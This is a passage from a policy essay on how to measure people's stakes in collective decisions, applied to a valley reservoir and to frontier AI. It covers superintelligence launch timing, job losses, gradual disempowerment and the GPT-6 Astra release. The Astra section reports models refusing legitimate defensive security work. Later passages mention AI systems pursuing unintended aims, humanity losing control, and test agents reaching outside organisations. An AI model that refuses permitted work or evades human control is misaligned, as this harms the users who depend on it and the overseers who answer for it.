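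The criteria would need changing before anyone used them to weight votes. Scope describes a group, not one person's stake. If the reservoir displaces 200 people, all 200 can vote, so their number already affects the result. Multiplying each person's weight by 200 would count that number twice. The principles also include no formula for combining the criteria, so they can't be used to determine whether one death is more severe than the removal of 200 people from their homes.

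Under the principles, a company should consult the people it may affect, but it ranks the harms itself. Consulting people also doesn't reveal what they have at stake if they don't know the alternatives. In May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto, which had publicly committed to the principles, destroyed two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to reach iron ore worth about A$135 million. People had first used the shelters at least 46,000 years ago. For the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, the harm was grave and irreversible. A parliamentary inquiry heard that Rio Tinto had considered four designs for the mine, three of which would have avoided the shelters, but had told the owners about only the fourth.

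### Who should do the measuring?

People know more about their own lives than any official does, but they may exaggerate their stakes if a higher figure gives them more say. Requiring them to spend time or effort to be heard can limit this. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that low turnout among people with little at stake can sometimes have the same effect as weighting votes. Suppose 40% of voters have a lot at stake and the other 60% have little. If more than a third of the majority stay at home while the whole minority votes, the minority wins.

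But taking part is harder for some people than for others. A night-shift worker may miss a meeting that matters to her, while a retired neighbour attends out of curiosity. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren warns that consultations in which people choose whether to take part tend to favour well-organised groups and permanent lobbyists. Some agencies instead invite a nearly random sample of the affected public. This gives people who rarely speak up a better chance of being heard, though someone still has to decide who counts as affected.

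**An official** can compare evidence from different people, and could have distinguished Ellison's stake from a distant shopper's. But she may have poor information, or the people she assesses may influence her. In 2013, a state minister approved the destruction of the shelters at Juukan Gorge. An excavation the next year showed that they were much more important than earlier surveys had suggested, but the law had no procedure for reconsidering the approval. It let landholders, including mining companies, appeal against a minister's decision, but gave the traditional owners no such right. Rights of appeal should at least extend to the people whose losses the official may have underestimated.

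Institutions can use land ownership or age as a proxy for stakes. Land records and birth certificates are cheap to use, and anyone can check them. People can manipulate some proxies, as the Court feared they would with short leases, but they can't change their age. Bengtson and Albertsen argue in *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens* that the all-affected principle gives a reason to give less weight to most votes cast by people aged 70 and over in most decisions. Older people may have as many interests at stake as younger people, but a decision will usually affect those interests for less time.

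They suggest that the difference may matter more in referendums, such as the one on Brexit, because referendum results tend to last longer than ordinary laws. They add that the type of decision is only a proxy for how long it will affect people, since some ordinary laws outlast referendum results.

Age can rank people's stakes wrongly even when it predicts their remaining years perfectly. Suppose a woman of 75 with ten years to live has a home below a dam, and a man of 25 lives safely on a hill. If there is a 1% chance that the dam fails and kills her, her expected loss is 0.1 years. He has nothing at stake if he doesn't need the water. Where they live would be a better proxy for their stakes than age, and no harder to check.

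When a weighted vote is lopsided, rough estimates of people's stakes may not change the result. But if a proxy gives zero to someone who has a stake, no multiplier can correct it. The most serious errors in these cases came from leaving out whole groups. If every resident had a minimum vote, the valley would need flood maps and leases only to identify who should have more. People whom these records missed could present their own evidence to an official and appeal the decision.

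### Do unequal weights mark some people as lesser?

Even accurate weights may be objectionable if an authority assigns them publicly. Relational egalitarians hold that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, and two of them, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, think this requires equal votes. If Ben's vote counts for three and Carla's for one, the valley seems to have ranked him above her.

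Bengtson replies that people are always equal in some particular respect, so we should ask which kind of equality unequal weights would damage. He argues that people whose votes have different weights because of their stakes can still be equals in moral worth, knowledge and social standing. He even thinks unequal weights are sometimes more just from a relational egalitarian perspective.

His case is strongest when the weights change with the decision. Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes implied that others had worse judgement, and it would have applied at every election. Ben's extra weight implies only that he has more to lose from the reservoir, and Carla might have more weight when the valley votes on her children's school. But if the same people had low weights on nearly every question, they would have reason to see themselves as a lower class of voter, whatever the official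 explanation. Landless residents of the Tulare district, for example, had no vote in any of its elections.

Warren is more pessimistic about how the public would react. He fears that unequal votes would also weaken support for social justice, because people who pay for schools and health care would lose power relative to those who rely on them most. He offers no experiment to support this prediction. It applies less to a single vote on a reservoir than to general elections, where the same taxpayers might have less power year after year.

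Lebrun argues in *Should all votes have equal weight?* that the valid objections to weighted votes come from a trade-off that a group already faces when it decides whether to vote. On this view, a group that has chosen to vote should also accept weights, to be consistent. This doesn't seem to answer the complaint about status, because someone who loses an ordinary vote had as much formal power as each person who outvoted her, while someone with a lower weight had less.

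The effect of weights on status also depends on the society. Bengtson and Albertsen conclude that relational egalitarianism can favour giving older people more weight than younger people, depending on how the groups relate to each other. Where older people are already treated as a burden, giving their votes less weight could make that treatment worse, even if the official reason was only that they had fewer years left.

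Brighouse and Fleurbaey face a similar problem when they ask whether people with poor moral judgement should have less power. They would allow this only where the differences can be measured in "publicly defensible ways". Age meets this standard for children because most children develop at a similar pace, so a minimum voting age carries no stigma. They see no acceptable way to make such distinctions among adults above a threshold of competence.

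They apply this requirement to competence, but it could reasonably apply to stakes too. A person with a lower weight should be able to check the facts behind it and see why they matter to the decision. Assessed land values passed the first part of this test in Tulare, because the records were available. They failed the second part for Ellison, because the value of a person's farmland doesn't show whether a flood will destroy his home. A map of likely flood depths could pass both parts. Carla can check that her house is on higher ground than Elif's, and that fact doesn't suggest that she is a lesser citizen.

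## What do the measures say about frontier AI?

Decisions about frontier AI raise the valley's problems on a larger scale. A single decision could put everyone's life at risk, lengthen billions of lives, put some people out of work and give others more power over them.

### Launching superintelligence now or never

Superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how launching such a system would change the life expectancy of people alive today. In his simplest model, the only options are to launch it now or never.

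Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

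(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The threshold is this high because Bostrom assumes that success multiplies remaining life by 35. He also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years, which lowers the threshold to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 67%.

Bostrom's other variants are mostly more cautious. In one, people care less about a year of life the further off it is. With a discount rate of 3% a year, his formula makes a life with a constant annual death rate m worth 1/(m + 0.03) years. That is about 18 years without superintelligence and 33 after a successful launch, so by the author's arithmetic the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. In another, people are averse to risk. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. He finds that realistic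 risk aversion lengthens the best delay but doesn't change the overall picture.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting. Safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, but people go on dying of other causes. In this model, a long wait is best only if the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore tends to favour building the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deployment.

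In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom doesn't claim to settle what anyone should do. He counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. He also notes that nobody controls the launch date, and that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving development into military projects or less cautious countries. In a note to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

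### What the critics say is missing

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds these disclaimers inadequate. He blames Bostrom for publishing the case for existing people first, because policymakers might act on it before anyone has analysed the rest. He has three further objections.

The first is that the model leaves out everyone who might live later. A measure of stakes can't easily include them, because it compares a person's welfare under two options, and someone who is never born has no welfare under one of them. But many existing people want humanity to continue. An interest-based measure could count that among their long-range goals, and for some it might outweigh a few extra years of life.

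The second objection is that Bostrom counts how long and how well people live instead of what they prefer. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. If he is right, most people's stakes weigh against launching even at risks far below 97%.

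Third, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Revising the model could not answer this objection, because it concerns who may decide. Similarly, a surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

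The model also has only two outcomes, success for everyone or death for everyone. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of failure could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 20% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of one person in five, chosen at random, because each person's prospects are the same in both cases. But someone who cares about humanity's survival will think the first is much worse, while someone who objects to sacrificing a known number of people for the rest may think the second is worse. An ex ante measure of each person's own welfare can't reflect either concern.

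### Someone with 60 years left and someone with 8

Bostrom's averages conceal large differences between people. Suppose Jonas is 25 and has 60 years left on average, while Karin is 80 and has 8. If a successful launch gives each of them 1,400 years and the risk of failure is 20%, each can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Jonas gives up 60 years and Karin gives up 8, so his expected gain is 1,060 years and hers is 1,112. The figures for Jonas and Karin are this report's, not Bostrom's.

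| What success brings, and the risk of failure | Jonas's expected change, in years | Karin's expected change, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, 20% | +1,060 | +1,112 |
| 1,400 years of life, discounted at 3% a year, 20% | +4.6 | +19.6 |
| 20 extra years, 20% | +4 | +14.4 |
| 20 extra years, 50% | −20 | +6 |

In the first row, Karin's and Jonas's stakes differ by only 5%, because what they would give up is tiny compared with what they might gain. This supports equal votes only if people can expect to live for centuries and value distant years as much as near ones. If success adds 20 years, Karin's stake is 3.6 times Jonas's at a risk of 20%. At a risk of 50%, Jonas has the larger stake and they disagree about whether to launch, because he gains from a launch only if the risk is below 25%, while Karin gains at any risk up to 71%.

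In the last case, Jonas and Karin would tie if their votes had equal weight, but Jonas would win by 20 to 6 if votes were weighted by stakes. The expected size of the change was the better measure for deciding who gets to vote. By that measure, Jonas already has more at stake than Karin when the risk is 20%, at 28 years compared with 17.6.

Jonas's and Karin's stakes also depend on which options are on the ballot. Suppose success brings 1,400 years, the risk is 20% today, and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, to about 13% after four years. By Bostrom's formula for the expected years of life after a delay, a four-year wait adds 22 years for Jonas and subtracts 379 for Karin, because she has a 39% chance of dying before the launch. They agree on "now or never", with nearly equal stakes, but disagree on "now or in four years", where her stake is about 17 times his. The ratio is this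 large partly because of the model's constant death rate, which gives Jonas a 6% chance of dying within four years. At the rate Bostrom cites for healthy people aged 20 to 25, that chance would be about 0.3%. Waiting would then add nearly 100 years for Jonas, and Karin's stake would be about four times his.

Bostrom concludes from differences like these that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Prioritarian weighting therefore favours launching sooner.

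What the poor stand to gain or lose from a launch depends on whether they would get the new medicine. Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who would share in the benefits. Suppose Jonas is poor and has only a 10% chance of receiving a treatment that adds 20 years. He would still face the 20% risk, so he now expects to lose 10.4 years from a launch instead of gaining 4.

People's concern for their families can also reverse the direction of a stake. If Jonas is Karin's grandson, and she gives a year of his life at least a third as much weight as a year of her own, his expected loss of 20 years outweighs her gain of 6, so she would oppose a launch at a risk of 50%. Bostrom thinks such concern roughly cancels out, since the young care about their parents as the old care about their grandchildren. That may be true of the world's total, but it isn't true of each person.

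### Does everyone have an equal stake in avoiding extinction?

Now suppose the launch fails and everyone dies. Measured afterwards, Jonas's loss is 60 years and Karin's is 8, so his is 7.5 times hers. A newborn with 80 years left has lost even more. But each of them has lost everything they had left, so it's natural to say that nobody has more at stake in extinction than anyone else.

Several measures support that thought. If the unit is the share of a person's remaining life, Jonas and Karin both lose 100%. Their life-plan scores are also equal, because extinction blocks all their plans. The newborn has no plans yet, but extinction prevents her from ever forming any, and Angell's principle covers that too. An interest-based measure also gives equal losses if everyone has the same fixed budget of points. Without a fixed budget, the losses are equal if people have the same number of interests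 and those interests are equally important, regardless of how many years each person had left to pursue them.

Jonas and Karin have unequal stakes if the group counts years of life or the number of options lost. Their stakes are also unequal if the group measures subjection, because whoever controls the launch could take 60 years from Jonas but only 8 from Karin.

The measures that yield equality all set the same maximum loss for everybody. The drawback is that this maximum also made Elif's death count as only slightly worse than the loss of Ben's farm.

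Moreover, measuring stakes as shares of remaining life gives Jonas and Karin an equal stake in extinction but very unequal stakes in the launch. Twenty extra years would lengthen Jonas's remaining life by a third and multiply Karin's by 3.5. A launch with a 20% risk is therefore worth +0.07 to him and +1.8 to her, a ratio of 27 to 1, compared with 3.6 to 1 when stakes are measured in years.

On another view, the old have almost no stake in extinction. Bostrom describes this "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live beyond that age. Jonas would lose 45 years that count and Karin none. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because people of Karin's age don't seem to hold it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

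Treating people's stakes as equal is most defensible when deciding who gets a say, since anyone a launch might kill is affected enough to meet any plausible threshold. Before using stakes to weight votes, people would have to agree on whether a death is worse the more years it takes away.

### Who loses when AI changes the job market?

Most AI systems affect people's lives without threatening their survival, and researchers have looked hardest for effects on work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compares how employment has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

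The measures show no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). In data from July 2025, this gap was 15%. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than more of them leaving their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly takes over tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do them.

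A gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of these young people are out of work. Someone who can't find a job as a programmer may become an electrician, which lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If each group starts with 100 people and 5 move from the first to the second, the ratio of employment between them becomes 95/105, a gap of almost 10%, even though nobody lost a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, the gap narrows when they control for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that when the first version of the study appeared, economists at Google blamed interest rates for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for exposure to interest rates and kept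 widening long after rates had peaked.

A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research mentions further studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed occupations in both the United States and Britain. By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. It relies on surveys from 2023 and 2024. Both findings could be true, because the American gap has grown since then and mostly concerns people whom firms didn't hire. The evidence that fewer young Americans are entering exposed occupations is currently better than the evidence about why.

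To use these results to measure stakes, we need to know what "exposure" means. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use two main measures. The first uses the language model GPT-4 to rate how far such models could take over or speed up the tasks in each occupation. The second is based on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help them with. Both measures describe an occupation's tasks, so everyone in that occupation gets the same score.

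Consider three people with high scores. Lena, who is 23, studied programming for four years and can't find a first job. Milan, also 23, applied to a call centre that has stopped hiring and found work in a shop for the same pay. Nadia is 50 and has been a programmer for decades, and AI tools have made her work more interesting. Multiplying the importance of each interest by the size of the change, as for the people in the valley, might give these invented scores:

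| Person | Importance × change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Career: 8 × −0.75; financial security: 8 × −0.25 | −8 |
| Milan | Working at the call centre: 1 × −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Nadia | Interesting work: 7 × +0.2 | +1.4 |

Exposure measures show whose work AI could change, but not that Lena has 16 times as much at stake as Milan, or that Nadia gains. To judge their stakes, officials would need to know what else each person could do, how much savings they have, and how much of their life they have built around the occupation. According to an article from Brookings, an American research institute, Manning and Aguirre (2026) examine which groups are most exposed and, separately, which could adapt if they lost their jobs. Using both would give a better proxy for stakes than exposure alone, although it still wouldn't measure how much Lena cares about programming.

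Lena's stake also depends on when it is measured. When she began her degree, she couldn't have known whether she would be among those who missed out. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, and that figure were her chance of losing a career to it, her stake would have been 0.19 × 8, or about 1.5. Once she has missed out, her stake is 8 if she would have got a job without AI, and zero if she wouldn't have. Nobody can tell which, because firms that hire fewer people don't record whom they would otherwise have hired.

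The choice of baseline also makes people like Lena easy to miss. Compared with last year, when she was a student without a job, she has lost nothing. Her loss appears only if we compare her life with the one she would have had without AI. Measures that use the status quo as the baseline count workers who lose jobs but miss people who never got a job because of AI, and the evidence suggests that this second group has been the most affected so far.

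That comparison measures Lena's stake in AI as a whole, but no company decides about all of AI. Suppose one company is deciding whether to release a system that would close off entry-level programming jobs, and a rival will release a similar one in six months regardless. Lena's stake in the first company's decision is only six months of a harder job market, just as Ben had little at stake in the reservoir once his lease was ending. She has far more at stake in a law that would bind both companies.

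### Who loses control?

People can also lose control over their lives while their welfare improves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen to nearly everyone without any AI system trying to seize power. In the paper's view, economies and states serve people both because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people's work. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and listen to them.

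If AI systems do the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that gain from replacing workers can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Firms and governments that hold back lose out to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but no longer influence how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get land, energy or food, because AI systems outbid them.

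The measures give very different results for relative disempowerment. Suppose Omar earns $40,000 a year. AI systems then replace him, and the state pays him $80,000 a year from taxes on them. If equal percentage changes in income matter equally, his stake is ln 2, or 0.69, a gain as large as Ben's loss on the same scale. He may also have more options, because he has more money and free time. But before, an employer who dismissed him could take away only a few months' pay, since he could find another job. Now the state can take away his whole income, and nobody else will hire him. Based on his welfare, he should vote for the change, but he is among those who lose most under a measure of subjection.

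Omar's case also shows a weakness of ex post measures. If the state never cuts the payments, a record of his income will show only gains. But his subjection increases on the day the payments begin, because it depends on what the state could do.

The strongest doubts about the scenario concern whether everyone would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson argues that people would still own the companies, land and machines. Income that no longer went to wages would go to these owners, who could have AI systems invest it. He also doubts that the leaders of the main states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if their AI systems gave them honest advice. He thinks a small group of people is more likely to gain power over the rest, unless AI systems pursue aims that people didn't intend. He adds that letting well-designed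 AI systems make decisions could give people more effective control, much as a good lawyer does for a client.

This disagreement matters less for most people's stakes than it seems to. Omar owns no shares and holds no office, so he depends on someone else's goodwill whether a few people keep power or nobody does. The disagreement matters a great deal for the owner of an AI company, who gains control in Davidson's version and loses it in the other. If everyone lost control, subjection would rise most for people who had been independent and less for those already at the mercy of an employer or an autocrat, who had less independence to lose. A measure of change can therefore give the least weight to people who are already the least free, much as adaptive preferences can cause a measure of welfare to understate deprivation.

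How likely this is remains unclear. Kulveit and colleagues reason from how institutions work and do not estimate its probability. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and change course, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. His historical comparisons are suggestive, but he gives no probabilities either. Resistance is also less reliable here than in earlier cases, because strikes and tax revolts work only while a state or company needs the people taking part.

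The probability affects the size of an ex ante stake, but not the ranking if everyone faces the same chance of the same change. Omar has more at stake than a rich shareholder whether that chance is 5% or 50%, if the change would make him more dependent than it would make her. The ranking is less stable for a launch of superintelligence, where a higher risk gives Jonas the larger stake instead of the smaller one.

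The table shows who has the largest stake in each case, whatever its direction.

| Measure | Decision or effect | Largest stake ex ante | Largest stake ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, in years of life | Launch; success brings 1,400 years; 20% risk | Karin, by 5% | Success: Karin, by 4%. Extinction: Jonas, by 7.5 times |
| Welfare, in years of life | Launch; success adds 20 years | Karin at 20% risk, Jonas at 50% | Success: equal. Extinction: Jonas |
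| Welfare, as a share of remaining life | Launch; success adds 20 years | Karin, at both 20% and 50% risk | Success: Karin. Extinction: equal |
| Interests | Fewer entry-level jobs | Young people who have built their plans on an exposed occupation and have few alternatives | Those among them who miss out because of AI |
| Autonomy: life plans | Extinction | Equal, if everyone faces the same risk | Equal |
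| Autonomy: subjection | Gradual disempowerment | People who live on wages and own little | If a few people keep power: the same group. If nobody does: people who had been most independent |

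## Could the measures guide who decides on frontier AI?

Jonas, Karin and Omar were easy to compare because we chose their remaining years and their incomes. A company or government deciding about a real AI system knows far less about the people the system will affect, and may have only a few weeks to learn more.

### What a usable measure needs

The measure has to rely on data that exist before the decision. Outsiders need to be able to check the results, because the organisation doing the measuring usually has a stake of its own. The measure should be hard to manipulate, both for that organisation and for people who would get more say by exaggerating their stakes. Officials must be able to defend it in public, especially to the people it leaves with less influence. Measuring also has to be quick enough to inform the decision, since a two-year survey can't help if a company plans to release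 its model next month.

The table shows each measure's grades on these criteria for decisions about frontier AI. The ex post grades apply to stakes measured in the outcome that actually occurs. All the grades are judgements, and several would be higher for a decision about a reservoir, where officials have maps, leases and records of past dam failures.

| Measure | Data in time | Others can check | Hard to manipulate | Publicly defensible | Speed |
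|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, ex ante | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Welfare, ex post | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Interests, ex ante | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Interests, ex post | Poor | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Autonomy, ex ante | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Autonomy, ex post | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |

An ex ante welfare measure is easy to compute and check, since anyone can rerun Bostrom's calculation with different figures in a few minutes. But nobody has data on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, or on how many years it would add to people's lives. Whoever supplies the probability largely determines the stakes. If a company puts the risk at 1% instead of 20%, Jonas's expected loss from his 60 remaining years falls from 12 years to 0.6, and the company has an obvious reason to prefer the lower figure. Years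 of life are easy to explain in public, though Karin may not accept that her death counts for 8 years and Jonas's for 60.

Officials can start applying an ex ante interest-based measure without probabilities. They can find out which patients depend on a hospital, or how many people have trained for an occupation, before anyone agrees on how likely an attack or a wave of layoffs is. Human rights law gives them a list of important interests that many governments already accept. Outsiders can check whether the hospital runs a certain program, but not whether a patient's interest should be scored 6 or 8.

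The autonomy grades average two very different kinds of evidence. Contracts and laws often show who can cut off a service or stop a payment, so outsiders can detect subjection before anyone abuses the power. Finding out whose life plans depend on the service takes slow interviews. A company can also make subjection look smaller by promising not to use a power it keeps.

Stakes measured after the outcome come too late to determine who votes. They are better suited to courts, compensation and reviews, which can use medical or payroll records instead of forecasts. Even then, the records may not show what the decision caused, such as whether employers would have hired the programmers if there were no AI. But officials can use one kind of ex post measure in advance by listing what each group would lose in each possible outcome, without estimating how likely the outcomes are.

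### Two existing tools

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The Act calls organisations that use AI systems deployers, and those that develop them providers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, when they use systems the Act classes as high-risk, except those for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses a high-risk system to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance.

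Suppose a town council wants software to rank applications for housing benefit. It has to:

1. describe the process in which it will use the software;
2. state for how long and how often it will use it;
3. identify the categories of people whom the software is likely to affect, such as applicants and their children;
4. identify the specific risks of harm to these people, using information from the provider;
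5. describe how staff will oversee the software;
6. plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The council then sends the results to a regulator on a standard form. It may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, and it has to update the assessment if the facts change.

Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. But Article 27 sets no scale for either, so the council doesn't have to grade the harms or compare one group's losses with another's. The result is a list of groups and possible setbacks, much like the first step of an ex ante interest-based measure. Article 27 doesn't require the council to ask applicants what they have at stake, and although they can complain afterwards, they get no influence over whether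 the council uses the software. The assessment requirement may also be delayed, because the AI Omnibus, a law in force since July 2026, postpones several obligations for high-risk systems, as Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* notes.

The larger gap for frontier AI is that Article 27 applies to organisations that use a system for particular purposes, but not to a company deciding whether to release a general-purpose model.

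HUDERIA could cover that decision. It is a voluntary method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Companies and public bodies can use it at any point in a system's life, including its design. *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the work into four parts. First, a team describes the system, the people it may affect, and the features of its design and use that make harm more likely. At this stage the team also makes an initial estimate of the possible harms and considers whether anyone should build the system at all. Second, it may consult the people the system could affect. Third, it works out how each harm could come about and grades it. Fourth, it plans how to prevent or repair the harms, and it reviews the assessment as conditions change.

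The grades cover a harm's probability and the three parts of severity in the UN's principles for business: its scale, its scope and whether it can be reversed. Scope here includes how long the harm lasts. Teams may judge probability qualitatively, and they choose how to combine the grades, for example with a formula, a matrix or a set of rules. Two teams could therefore follow the method and still rank the same harms differently. Reversibility compares people with their situation before the harm, which makes the status quo the baseline. A team could easily overlook Lena, who never had the job that AI may have kept her from getting.

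HUDERIA focuses more on affected people than Article 27 does. It advises teams to seek the views of people at disproportionate risk, people who are especially vulnerable, and people with little ability to influence the system's design. But consultation is optional, and the people consulted provide information but gain no power over the decision. A team may also stop after the first part if the harms look insignificant or unlikely. Elif might be left out at that point because her risk is only 1%, even though a dam failure would kill her.

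### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a real decision on which we can test the measures. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity under its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. The rating means that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI chose to release the model but limit its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

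The company knew a good deal about the model beforehand. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also expected its safety checks to block some legitimate work, including defensive work. *Path to Astra* doesn't estimate how likely a serious attack was or how many people it could harm, and a welfare-based measure would need both figures.

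OpenAI made the decision under its own framework, and its account mentions no public consultation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI released the model itself much more widely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a release that began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, followed by paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days.

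There was time to ask more people. By 10 August, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) appeared, OpenAI had announced that it was delaying Astra because of its hacking abilities. That left at least 24 days before the rollout, enough to list the main groups the release would affect and ask them some questions.

Three invented people represent some of these groups. Petra is a patient at a hospital whose software has undiscovered flaws. Quentin protects a small water company's network and has no early access. Rosa does the same job for a bank and is one of the testers. The table compares the limited release with a full one.

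| Person | Welfare | Interests | Subjection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | Gains if the limits hinder attackers more than defenders, and loses if they don't | Health | Less exposed to attackers, if the limits work |
| Quentin | Works less effectively | Doing his job well | Depends on OpenAI to let him in |
| Rosa | Little change, since she has access either way | Little change | Depends on OpenAI to keep her in |

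A welfare-based measure would have required OpenAI to state how it weighed Petra's safety against Quentin's work, but it would not have made Petra's vote useful. In the valley, Ben's vote could show which option was better for him because he knew whether he wanted to keep the farm. Petra's interests depend on whether the limits hinder attackers more than defenders, and she knows less about that than OpenAI does. Her vote would be a guess about computer security, and giving it more weight wouldn't make the guess more accurate.

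An interest-based measure would have shown that Quentin was worth asking. He knows how the limits hinder him, and his customers' need for clean water is a better reason to give him early access than the size of his employer's budget. His problem was also foreseeable, since Axios had reported in August that many defenders were already running into refusals from frontier models. Forlini adds that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was attacked in July, it resorted to a Chinese open-source model because Anthropic's models refused to help. The measure would also have excluded the interests of criminals who wanted the full release to harm others.

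An autonomy-based measure would have drawn attention to who controls access. The limits may protect Petra from attackers, but they also let OpenAI choose which defenders get the best tools. If Quentin could appeal a refusal to an independent body, he would depend less on OpenAI's goodwill without attackers gaining anything.

No measure would have produced a complete list of affected parties. In 2026, AI agents under test reached external organisations that no prior list would have included. Organisers can allow for this by letting people add themselves to the list if they provide evidence that they are affected.

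OpenAI has since widened access. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that a small group of approved customers got it first and that others on the same tier would follow within weeks, with a separate group for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI is also offering early access to Astra to more organisations and to individual researchers. Quentin might now qualify, but access would not give him a say in the rules. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (The Vanguard USA) reports that some security researchers still complain that the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed.

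Governments have had better access than small companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the bodies to which the company has given cyber models, but doesn't specify which have Astra. These agencies can look after some of Petra's interests, but she has no direct influence over how they do it.

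The later results also include a benefit that an ex post review could miss. An early search with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated high-severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. Many Firefox users are probably safer as a result, but few will ever know, so a survey of how their lives had changed would not detect the improvement.

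### How much power, and for whom?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, distinguish six levels of public power over decisions about AI.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company or government decides alone |
| 1 | A public process gives it advice |
| 2 | A public process produces a specific decision, which takes effect unless the company or government changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
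| 3 | The public process is binding |
| 4 | A condition set in advance starts a binding process automatically |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

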